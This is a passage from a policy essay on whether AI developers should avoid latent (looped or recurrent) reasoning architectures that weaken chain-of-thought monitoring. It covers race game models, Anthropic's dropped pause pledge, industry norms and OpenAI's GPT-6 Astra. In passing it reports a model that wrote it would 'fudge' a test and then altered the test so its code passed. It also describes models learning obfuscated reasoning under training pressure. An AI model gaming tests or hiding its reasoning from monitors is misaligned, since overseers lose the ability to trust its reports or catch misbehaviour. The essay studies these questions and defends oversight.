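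Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be irrational and never stop. If detection takes two units of time on average, their formulas give three ranges of trust, meaning the chance each firm assigns to its rival being rational. Below about 9%, both firms always race. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or all race forever. Above 17%, a firm can gain by stopping first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that falls as trust rises, reaching about 4% at 50% trust.

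Greater transparency can make matters worse. The table shows what happens when each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay in learning that a rival has stopped | Possible outcomes between rational firms |
|---|---|
| Longer than 2.3 units | Stopping at once or racing forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 units | Racing forever only |
| Shorter than 0.56 units | Stopping at once remains possible, and the limit on the chance of racing forever starts to fall |

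When a firm can find out fairly quickly whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof before stopping itself. Both firms then wait, and a joint stop that would have worked with slower detection fails. Stopping first is worthwhile only if detection is very fast.

These trust levels are low because the example is so dangerous that disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. If the disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas give a required trust level of about 38%, and the middle range disappears. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much trust real developers need.

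Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sums up the lesson as "trust, but verify" and compares it with nuclear arms control (*Import AI 468*). That fits the model as long as verification is fast, since a modest improvement in transparency without more trust could do harm. Verification is currently weak for latent reasoning, and much of what outsiders know about GPT-6 Astra's design comes from press reports. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

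The race model fits latent reasoning imperfectly. A developer that forgoes latent reasoning keeps improving its AI models in other ways, and it can reverse its decision later, since Z.ai's experience suggests that adding loops to a finished model takes few resources. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, races may go beyond the ceiling, but the threat of restarting can support an agreement to stop well before the ceiling.

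The danger from hidden reasoning also lasts as long as developers use the models. In a variant of the model in *Racing to Ruin* where the risk persists after development stops, a firm weighs its gain from progress against how much the risk would grow, not how large it already is. Firms that already face severe danger race for longer, because they have less future profit to protect.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy prematurely, especially when rivals use similar technology. It also finds that firms may delay to learn from a rival's experiments. This second incentive favours holding back, because a developer that waits can learn from others whether looping works at frontier scale. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large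 enough market race to build artificial general intelligence even when they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Widespread adoption of latent reasoning would therefore not prove that it was worth the risk, even to the companies adopting it.

### What a lone holdout could gain

Restraint by one developer can set a precedent. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Rivals can also respond quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*,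 2026).

But Anthropic's rivals copied measures that were fairly easy to adopt, such as writing a policy or giving evaluators office badges. These examples are only weak evidence that rivals would also forgo latent reasoning, because that, unlike the earlier measures, might make their models less capable.

A holdout could also show that the monitorability tax is bearable. If its models kept up with rivals' looped models on long, difficult tasks, that would be evidence small experiments cannot provide. But the holdout could fall behind for unrelated reasons, such as having fewer chips, and this would look like proof that forgoing latent reasoning sacrifices too much capability. Its models might also match rivals' on quality but cost more to run, because long written reasoning uses more computing power. Inc. Russia notes that this can add to both expense and waiting time for companies that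 handle millions of queries.

Legible reasoning helps a developer find faults in its own models, but only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise what it writes. Avoiding latent reasoning doesn't guarantee that. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents in which Anthropic's training put pressure on what its models wrote in their chains of thought. Such training can make bad behaviour look accidental, and later models can pick up the habit if they are trained on the affected text. Redwood adds that preserving readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, so a developer that made it one might do better.

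Customers might value readable reasoning too, especially if they let AI agents work inside their systems. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence that they would pay more for it. There is better evidence that it would help with recruitment. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that companies fear losing staff who conclude that their employer is behaving badly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that both it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence.

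A developer that already accepts a rule's disadvantages is also more believable when it asks lawmakers to impose that rule on everyone. Companies that ask for regulation have a credibility problem. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that technology companies have long asked for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has dismissed Amodei's pacing plan as an attempt to impose costs that only large companies can afford.

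A developer that holds back alone answers the charge of hypocrisy but not Sacks's objection, because a large company can afford restraint too. The developer's lobbying also has to match its conduct. Wiblin criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill under which a government order to stop training would need a court's approval and would expire after 45 days.

Acting alone also avoids negotiating with competitors. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

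### What it could lose

The direct cost of holding back alone is lost revenue. A developer whose computing budget doubled every six months could make up a 30% shortfall, the top of the estimated range for limited looping, in a little over two months. The loss would be real, but a large developer could survive it.

A holdout that falls behind may also find it harder to stay careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant played a company racing against one competitor. Players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round, for ten rounds on average, and the one with the most progress won. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices. Real companies have boards, lawyers and much more to lose, but the result suggests that they too will find restraint hardest to maintain when it has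 left them behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the best-known objection to acting alone. If a careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied this argument to countries in September 2026, saying that America can't pause because China won't. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, reply that the contest with China isn't really a race and isn't worth pursuing.

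Even if Bessent is right about pausing, a developer that only forgoes loops keeps training and releasing models. If it falls two months behind but stays at the frontier, less careful rivals gain little influence. His objection would be stronger if forgoing loops put the developer at a severalfold disadvantage. The objection also assumes that the developer making it is more careful than its rivals, which most developers can persuade themselves is true. Any company that believes it should lead can use the same argument to justify matching the least careful company.

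Critics also say that one company's restraint hardly changes the total risk. That is true in the illustrative assurance game, where the combined loss is 10 whether one developer adopts or both do, so holding out achieves nothing once the rival has adopted. In the prisoner's dilemma, harms add up, and the two developers together lose 4 points if one adopts and 8 if both do. A developer that holds out against a rival that has adopted gives up one point and saves the rival five. When harms add up like this, a developer that cares about the public as well as its profits has a reason to hold out alone, even though adopting would give it a higher payoff.

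### Anthropic's pause pledge

The history of Anthropic's policy shows how a much larger unilateral promise fared under competition. The original version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

The pledge was always less firm than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have urged the US government to regulate.

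Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic said that catastrophic risk depends on all developers, so it could not commit alone to everything it thought the industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the flexible new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to get free, and a promise that a company can drop under pressure doesn't protect against that.

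Another, subtler reason for Anthropic was that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A promise to avoid latent reasoning would similarly tempt engineers to describe a new design as something else, so such a promise needs a measurable limit.

Observers disagree about the change. Williams and Freund were initially negative but decided that openness about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

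The episode is strong evidence that an open-ended unilateral promise is fragile. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it gave up the pledge before the situation it feared had arisen. It needed no outsider's consent, because changes require only the approval of its board, which consults a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

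The episode is weaker evidence against less demanding forms of restraint. Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse and theft of its models, and promised to maintain some of them regardless of what its competitors did. Later, without a pledge requiring it to, Anthropic also pushed back its release schedule and delayed initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Amodei still argued that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

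Version 3.0 also replaced the pause pledge with promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead in building a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

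A policy's default matters as much as the conditions for departing from it. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if competitors fell short. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if Anthropic has a clear lead or competitors do more. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and this uncertainty now favours going ahead, where before it favoured caution.

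### When holding back alone makes sense

The case for acting alone is strongest for full recurrence, because it is the most dangerous form of latent reasoning and a developer gives up almost nothing by forgoing it today. A safety-focused developer should forgo it now, whatever its rivals do, and should decide this before it starts training.

The debate in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* shows why timing matters. One participant argues that reversing an architecture after training is extremely expensive, and that staff who have worked hard on a model will press for its release. The damage to monitoring may also appear only over several generations, by which time the developer depends on the design. Another participant replies that a design will be easier to stop once opponents have evidence that it harms monitoring. Both points are reasonable, but waiting is much riskier with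 full recurrence than with a small fixed loop, which a developer can study while long reasoning still has to go through text.

Acting alone to forgo limited looping makes sense under narrower conditions. The developer must be able to supply the extra computation and still stay near the frontier. It must also use the readable text it preserves, by monitoring it well and keeping training pressure off it. If it meets both conditions, its restraint reduces the risk from its own models, which is worthwhile if harms add up across developers. If one rival's model could cause most of the damage, the benefit comes mainly from persuading rivals to stop, so the developer needs good reason to think they will.

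A conditional promise lowers the cost of being wrong about rivals. The developer promises to keep its reasoning legible for as long as every other frontier developer does, and the promise lapses if one of them adopts latent reasoning. In the assurance game, each developer already wants to behave this way, so the promise mainly gives its rival confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers have to make the promise, and each has to notice quickly if the other breaks it. Suppose that a developer breaks its promise and enjoys the lone adopter's payoff for a fraction f of the period before its rival matches it. Its average payoff is

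1 × f − 4 × (1 − f) = 5f − 4

Only if f is greater than 0.8 is this more than the 0 it would get by staying legible. With these payoffs, the developer gains from breaking its promise only if it can keep its advantage for more than 80% of the period. The other developer could match a breach quickly because loops are easy to add to a finished model.

Under such a promise, the developer should hold back by default, and the promise should lapse only on good evidence that a rival has crossed a stated limit. Otherwise, a rumour would be enough to end it. If the promise lapses, the developer should be free to match the rival but not to go further.

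The limit also has to be one that rivals haven't already crossed. A promise that lapsed when the first looped frontier model was released would have ended with Astra in September 2026, if reports of its design are right. A promise about full recurrence could still hold. For limited looping, a developer could promise never to exceed the greatest opaque serial depth among its rivals' models, with an allowance for growth from ordinary scaling. If every developer kept that promise, none would use loops to raise the maximum.

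## The 2025 joint paper and the industry norms that followed

Developers could more easily make a conditional promise to keep their models' reasoning readable if they already agreed that this was worth doing. By July 2025, many of their senior researchers did agree. That month, about 40 people from rival companies, a government institute and several research groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and later industry guidance and policy proposals built on it. The paper contains no promise to avoid latent reasoning, though some people came to treat it as one.

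### What the authors asked developers to do

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gave two reasons to expect that a monitor could learn something from a chain of thought. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it may still write out its reasoning out of habit. Text that a model needs is better evidence, because training could remove the habit without making the model less capable. The paper said it was unclear how much of the misbehaviour that monitors had already caught was visible because the model needed to write out its reasoning, and how much was visible out of habit.

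They listed several ways developers could lose this visibility, including more reinforcement learning, rewards for how a model's reasoning looks, and new architectures. On new architectures, they cited the Coconut and Huginn papers and warned that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

The paper cited those two models together, which blurred the distinction between looping within a token and full recurrence. That distinction later became important. The paper left to future research how much latent reasoning would be too much and whether a hybrid design could keep part of the reasoning visible.

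In the joint paper's December 2025 revision, the researchers ask frontier developers to work out standard ways of measuring monitorability. Once credible tests exist, developers should run them periodically and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, unless the tests prove to have no safety value. Developers should also weigh the scores with other evidence when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if a model became harder to monitor during training, its developer might go back to an earlier saved version.

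The paper's advice on architecture is mild. A developer "might consider whether to proceed" with a design whose chain of thought nobody can monitor, and document its decision in the system card if it deploys the model. A company could build a fully recurrent model, explain why in one paragraph of the system card, and still follow the advice completely.

The paper warned that firm commitments to protect chains of thought in their current form might get in the way of better safety methods. Its example was process supervision, in which developers reward a model for the quality of its reasoning steps as well as for right answers. This might make a model reason more safely while making its text a less faithful record of that reasoning. That is a good reason not to promise that training will never touch the chain of thought, but it is a weak objection to a promise to avoid full recurrence, because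 process supervision needs readable steps to reward.

### Whose names were on the paper

The revised version lists 41 authors.

| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Amazon, Magic, Meta and Scale AI | 1 each |
| Universities, non-profits and independent research groups | 9 |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 joint paper. Four others endorsed it: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, listed in the paper under the Center for AI Safety, also advised xAI on safety (Fortune, 2025).

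Most of the leading American developers therefore had an employee or adviser on the list, but none had signed as a company. According to a note on the first page, the paper gives the views of its individual authors, not necessarily those of their institutions. The paper was not binding on anyone, including the companies whose senior staff wrote it.

None of the authors listed a Chinese developer as an affiliation. ByteDance released its looped Ouro models later in 2025, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.4 a year after that. OpenAI had six authors on the paper and reportedly used loops in Astra anyway. In September 2026 two of the authors, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak (by then at OpenAI), called for a commitment across companies to avoid unmonitorable designs, so they evidently didn't consider the paper to be such a commitment.

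### The monitorability tax and three ways to coordinate

The joint paper barely discusses why a developer would keep reasoning readable if its rivals could save money by not doing so. Delaney, Guest and Araujo addressed that problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a September 2025 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They give an example of what readable reasoning can expose, from an experiment in which a model had to make some software work. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that the existing code passed.

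Delaney and colleagues compare the monitorability tax, which is what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable, with the benefit to society. The comparison matters because the tax might be far smaller than the benefit and still be more than any company would accept voluntarily. How much force an agreement needs depends on the size of the tax.

If the tax is low, companies could agree among themselves to keep their models monitorable. If it is too high for that, a state or national government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought. It could also refuse to buy models below a set level of monitorability. But a domestic law might push development abroad or leave the country's own companies behind. Governments worried about that would need an international agreement, which would be difficult but might be possible if the United States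 and China both saw chain-of-thought monitoring as important to their safety. The report also sketches ways to verify compliance with each kind of arrangement.

Nobody knew how large the efficiency penalty for forgoing neuralese would be. The team asked a mixed group of technical AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time artificial general intelligence arrived, though their answers varied hugely. One of the three co-authors guessed that coordination would probably fail if the penalty rose above a factor of about three.

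These multiples are easier to judge as delays. Suppose, as before, that a developer's computing budget doubles every six months. If it kept an agreement that a rival broke, it would fall behind by

delay in months = 6 × log₂(multiple of computation needed)

A 30% penalty would delay a company by about two months, a threefold penalty by about nine and a half months, and a tenfold penalty by about 20 months. A company might risk a two-month delay if it trusted a rival's promise, but it would be very unlikely to risk 20 months without a law. Even a law might not be enough if foreign competitors could ignore it.

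The tenfold figure is a guess about the future from a small, informal sample, and current measurements are far lower. If both are roughly right, developers would give up little by agreeing to avoid full recurrence today, but a lot once the technique improved. They should therefore agree before anyone gets full recurrence to work, although that is also when they have the least reason to think an agreement is urgent.

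### Whether a temporary agreement could backfire

The co-author who suggested the threefold limit also came to doubt that a successful agreement would necessarily help. In the good case, it would give researchers a few more years when they could partly see how AI systems reason. They could study those systems, test safeguards on them and use them for sensitive safety research. In the bad case, the agreement would hold for a while and then collapse. Developers would rush to apply their accumulated computing power to the newly permitted designs, and capabilities could jump. The co-author remained undecided but leaned towards preserving the chain of thought.

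The severity of the jump depends on the same multiples. If an agreement against limited looping broke down, developers would gain about two months' worth of progress at once, which is not very alarming. A tenfold gain from full recurrence would be worth about 20 months and would come with the loss of readable reasoning, so researchers would have the least insight into the models right after their biggest change.

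How fast developers could switch would also depend on what the agreement had covered. If they had promised only not to release fully recurrent models, and had kept improving them in private, they could switch very quickly. If the agreement had also limited large experiments, they would first have to solve the training problems that have so far kept such models small. That would slow the switch, but checking compliance would be much more intrusive. The risk of backfire is therefore a stronger reason to design an agreement that can be loosened in steps than to have no agreement.

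While the team was finishing the report, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo published chains of thought from OpenAI's o3 model that people found hard to decipher, though o3 still reasoned in text. This raised a different doubt, because the report had focused on new architectures as the most worrying threat. If ordinary reinforcement learning can make text unreadable by itself, an agreement on architecture might protect readability that training was already destroying. One possible remedy is to paraphrase a model's reasoning during training and have it continue from the paraphrase, so that it can't come to depend on phrases with private meanings. The co-author also took DeepSeek's considerable efforts to make R1's reasoning more readable as a sign that developers can influence readability.

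Delaney and colleagues recommend some steps that would be worth taking regardless of the size of the tax. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results. Governments should develop ways to verify compliance before they have a rule to enforce, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case efforts to keep the present one fail.

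### A preference from the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its January 2026 *Issue Brief* turned the researchers' suggestions into four recommended "industry norms". Under these norms, developers should publish monitorability evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. All else equal, they should also avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning.

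The last of these goes further than the 2025 paper because it tells developers which kind of architecture to favour. The brief describes the harm to monitoring as a "significant con" of latent reasoning, at least until researchers can get similar insight from a model's internal numbers. It doesn't specify how anyone would establish that this was possible.

The words "all else equal" make the norm much weaker. Developers consider latent reasoning because they expect a better or cheaper model, so all else is almost never equal. Read literally, the norm applies only when the options are otherwise equally good. Calling the loss of monitoring a significant drawback has more effect because it gives developers a reason to weigh against the expected gain, but each developer still decides how much the drawback matters.

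An example in the fourth norm is the closest the brief comes to specifying how much monitorability developers should give up for capability. Developers might reject a change that would "slightly increase" capability while making the chain of thought much more illegible. Most people would agree about that case. The brief gives no guidance on the harder case, where a change substantially increases capability but slightly reduces monitorability, perhaps followed by another such trade in the next model.

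A developer could also argue that limited looping complies with the norm. A model that runs its layers twice still needs text for long reasoning, so its architecture "requires" a chain of thought in much the same sense as an ordinary transformer's does. Only full recurrence clearly goes against the recommendation, and even then the brief allows other considerations to override it. Its example is again process supervision, which might prove worth using even if it made models harder to monitor.

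The Frontier Model Forum also declined to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning. It worries that publication would push developers to tidy up the text, making it less useful to monitors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* raised the same concern and made no recommendation either way. The concern is reasonable, but secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on what each company chooses to report, unless selected evaluators get access under confidential terms.

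### Is the chain of thought worth coordinating to protect?

The case for coordination depends on the chain of thought being worth protecting. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, disputed this in September 2026, after news of Astra's design. He called chain-of-thought monitoring so fragile that it was "an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He thought the work on preserving legibility had been worthwhile but objected to making it a principle. He expected strategies that depend on legibility to fail eventually, and thought uniting everyone around something so brittle was about as bad a safety posture as he could imagine.

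Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the prospect of a useful tool breaking later is no reason to break it early if it has no long-term replacement. He also denied that the method was fundamentally unsound, pointing to a whole literature, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far people can rely on it. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He wasn't too worried about a model with twice the effective layers of GPT-4, but he worried that developers would keep adding loops.

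The disagreement is partly about how soon a replacement will arrive. One OpenAI employee predicted that within a year researchers would have a way of monitoring models' internal computation that was at least as good as reading their chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research didn't expect strong, working methods of that kind so soon. He added that internal methods might be the better option within a year simply because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value by then.

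The tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* are good evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring is useful now. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's view that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own system after the event, so this is weaker evidence than the tests.

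Achiam's claim of brittleness also has support. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR paper, examines training that rewards only the final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may carry the habit over into its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer can reinforce the reasoning. A developer who never rewards or penalises the chain of thought could therefore still damage it. The researchers also found two countermeasures that improved the balance between monitorability and performance, so at least some of the damage is avoidable.

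Achiam and his critics are partly answering different questions. He is right that a company shouldn't rest its case for a model's long-term safety on text that the model may learn to control. That argument concerns how much to rely on the chain of thought, and it doesn't show that developers should stop protecting it. The 2025 paper recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety work. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind team that invests heavily in preserving readable reasoning while also preparing to lose it. The team expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get around them.

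His objection is stronger when the handicap from protecting oversight is large. It would make little sense for the industry to accept a tenfold one for a method that might stop working within a year anyway. The handicap is small today, so even a year of better oversight would justify avoiding full recurrence, though the case for avoiding limited looping is less clear. Avoiding either helps only as long as nothing else makes the chain of thought uninformative. Coordination could do harm if it led companies to put less effort into replacement oversight methods, or to treat a clean chain of thought as proof that a model was safe.

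### How the norms changed developers' behaviour

Shah and Farquhar believe that their team's work helped bring about "a tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is worth preserving. They recall that the prevailing view was that models' explanations were often unfaithful and therefore useless, and that they responded by arguing that models need the chain of thought for hard tasks. They are assessing their own influence, but researchers at competing companies did endorse the same argument in 2025, and the industry's own forum repeated it six months later.

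Developers also began to report more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests that December, five months after the joint paper called for published evaluations of this kind. In March 2026 OpenAI became the first developer to include in a standard model release a measurement of how much reading the model's reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI had its own uses for such tests, so the joint paper may not have caused this.

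Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made public by mid-October 2026 for five kinds of information. All three companies fully disclosed how much monitoring improved with access to the model's reasoning. They gave only partial information on the other four: outside access and architecture, whether people could read the reasoning text, whether that text reflected the model's actual reasoning, and how often harmful behaviour escaped the monitor. Each company used its own definitions and mostly private tests, so outsiders could not reproduce the results or rank the three models.

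The norms set no minimum score for monitorability, so a developer can report a drop of any size without violating them. No independent body routinely checks the figures, though Redwood Research has since proposed regular outside reviews. A company that ignores the recommendations faces no penalty beyond the disapproval of people who follow the subject.

That opinion does put some pressure on developers. When news of Astra's design came out in September 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if it was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry". Neither the joint paper nor the forum's brief contains a red line, so informal expectations had become stricter than the documents behind them. US Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Sam Altman about the model. OpenAI still released Astra with its reduced monitorability, and Davies and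 Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

Voluntary reporting also puts more reputational pressure on companies that test their models and publish the results. Much of what critics could say about Astra's monitorability came from tests that OpenAI had run and published itself, and a company that ran no such tests would have had no decline to report.

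## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and limited recurrent depth

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the informal rule against latent reasoning. If press reports are right, OpenAI built a frontier model with loops but kept them shallow enough that the model still has to write out long reasoning. That would be partial unilateral restraint. How much this restraint achieved depends on facts OpenAI has only partly disclosed.

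### From the first report to Pachocki's essay

On 1 September 2026, The Information first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The claim came from one anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development", as Hashim points out. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article likened the method to the one behind the research model Huginn and reported that OpenAI was limiting it to keep the chain of thought legible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes a company blog post from the same day, in which OpenAI promised to deploy Astra "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring".

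Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote, in a post that Hashim quotes, that if the report was accurate, this might be the worst setback for AI safety so far. He had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, made the same point to Kahn and called OpenAI's choice "potentially reckless".

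Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." He said the computation depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. His reply calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad, but now wrote that the design was less bad than he had assumed. He urged companies to go no further in that direction.

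OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the drop in monitorability among the most important safety facts about the launch, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements. Pachocki told reporters on a call that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

Pachocki published his promised explanation, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). He describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training, but writes that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". The essay doesn't mention recurrent depth.

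### What OpenAI confirmed

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information's unnamed source; Pachocki didn't deny it |
| OpenAI deliberately limits the looping | Press accounts, including Kahn's summary of what OpenAI researchers said |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, with no published calculation |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | Tests that OpenAI ran and published |
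| Architecture didn't cause its greater control over its chain of thought | OpenAI's stated belief, with no published experiment |
| It loops three or four times | An outsider's guess |

Press accounts of OpenAI's position seem to conflict. Axios reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's story, while Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Both could be accurate if OpenAI was disputing that looping had made Astra less transparent, not that Astra used loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post.

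Astra probably uses loops. If the report had been false, a flat denial would have ended the scare, but Pachocki gave a depth figure instead. Raschka, however, thinks the reporter may have misunderstood the method or been describing a different one. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that OpenAI deliberately reduced visibility to gain capability. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not confirmed this claim, and OpenAI told Axios that any reduction in how often the model writes out its reasoning was unintentional.

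### What "within a factor of two" establishes

Pachocki's figure appears to refer to the number of consecutive computing steps between one token and the next, which is what opaque serial depth measures. If it is accurate, Astra is not fully recurrent and still has to write out intermediate steps to reason for long.

The figure is also unremarkable by historical standards. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. At the 22% a year that Sheffield and colleagues estimate for conventional scaling, depth would have grown since then by a factor of

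1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.0

so an ordinary model without loops might by now be twice as deep as GPT-4. At equal depth, loops themselves make oversight no harder, and the forum post on Astra's architecture guesses that a looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor. Raschka adds that making a model bigger can reduce its need for written reasoning just as looping can, and gives the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol as an example.

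But Pachocki's statement compares OpenAI's current frontier models with a model from 2023, while the drop in monitorability depends on how Astra compares with its predecessor. The statement would be true if GPT-5.6 Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol. It could also be true if Astra and Sol had the same depth. Outsiders can't narrow the range, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Pachocki also didn't explain how he counted depth, and different methods can give very different totals for the same network.

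The statement doesn't give the number of loops either. The forum post's guess of three or four assumes that Astra's stack of layers is shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep. It also assumes that the whole stack repeats, but according to Kahn, OpenAI used the method for only part of the network. If, for illustration, GPT-4 had 100 layers and Astra has 80, Astra could run all 80 layers twice, or run ten of them 13 times and the rest once, without exceeding an effective depth of 200. A high loop count also doesn't necessarily make a model much deeper than usual. Huginn makes 32 passes but repeats only four layers, so its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132, not far above the 100 or so layers of an ordinary frontier model.

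Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger of Anthropic once proposed that an AI still relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 consecutive operations bypasses readable words. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 consecutive operations, so a model could loop 250 times before exceeding this limit. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has been asking complexity theorists about this, thinks such a generous limit offers no real protection, and he called a cap in the hundreds "a fake bound". He reports that the theorists so far agree that a cap on depth has to be very low to rule out much.

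The theorists' view fits some rough experimental evidence. Researchers have measured how long a task, in human working time, a model can do without a chain of thought. The forum post cites their estimate that this time doubles whenever the number of layers rises by a factor of 1.3. On that relationship,

growth in unwritten reasoning time = 2^(log(depth multiple) / log 1.3)

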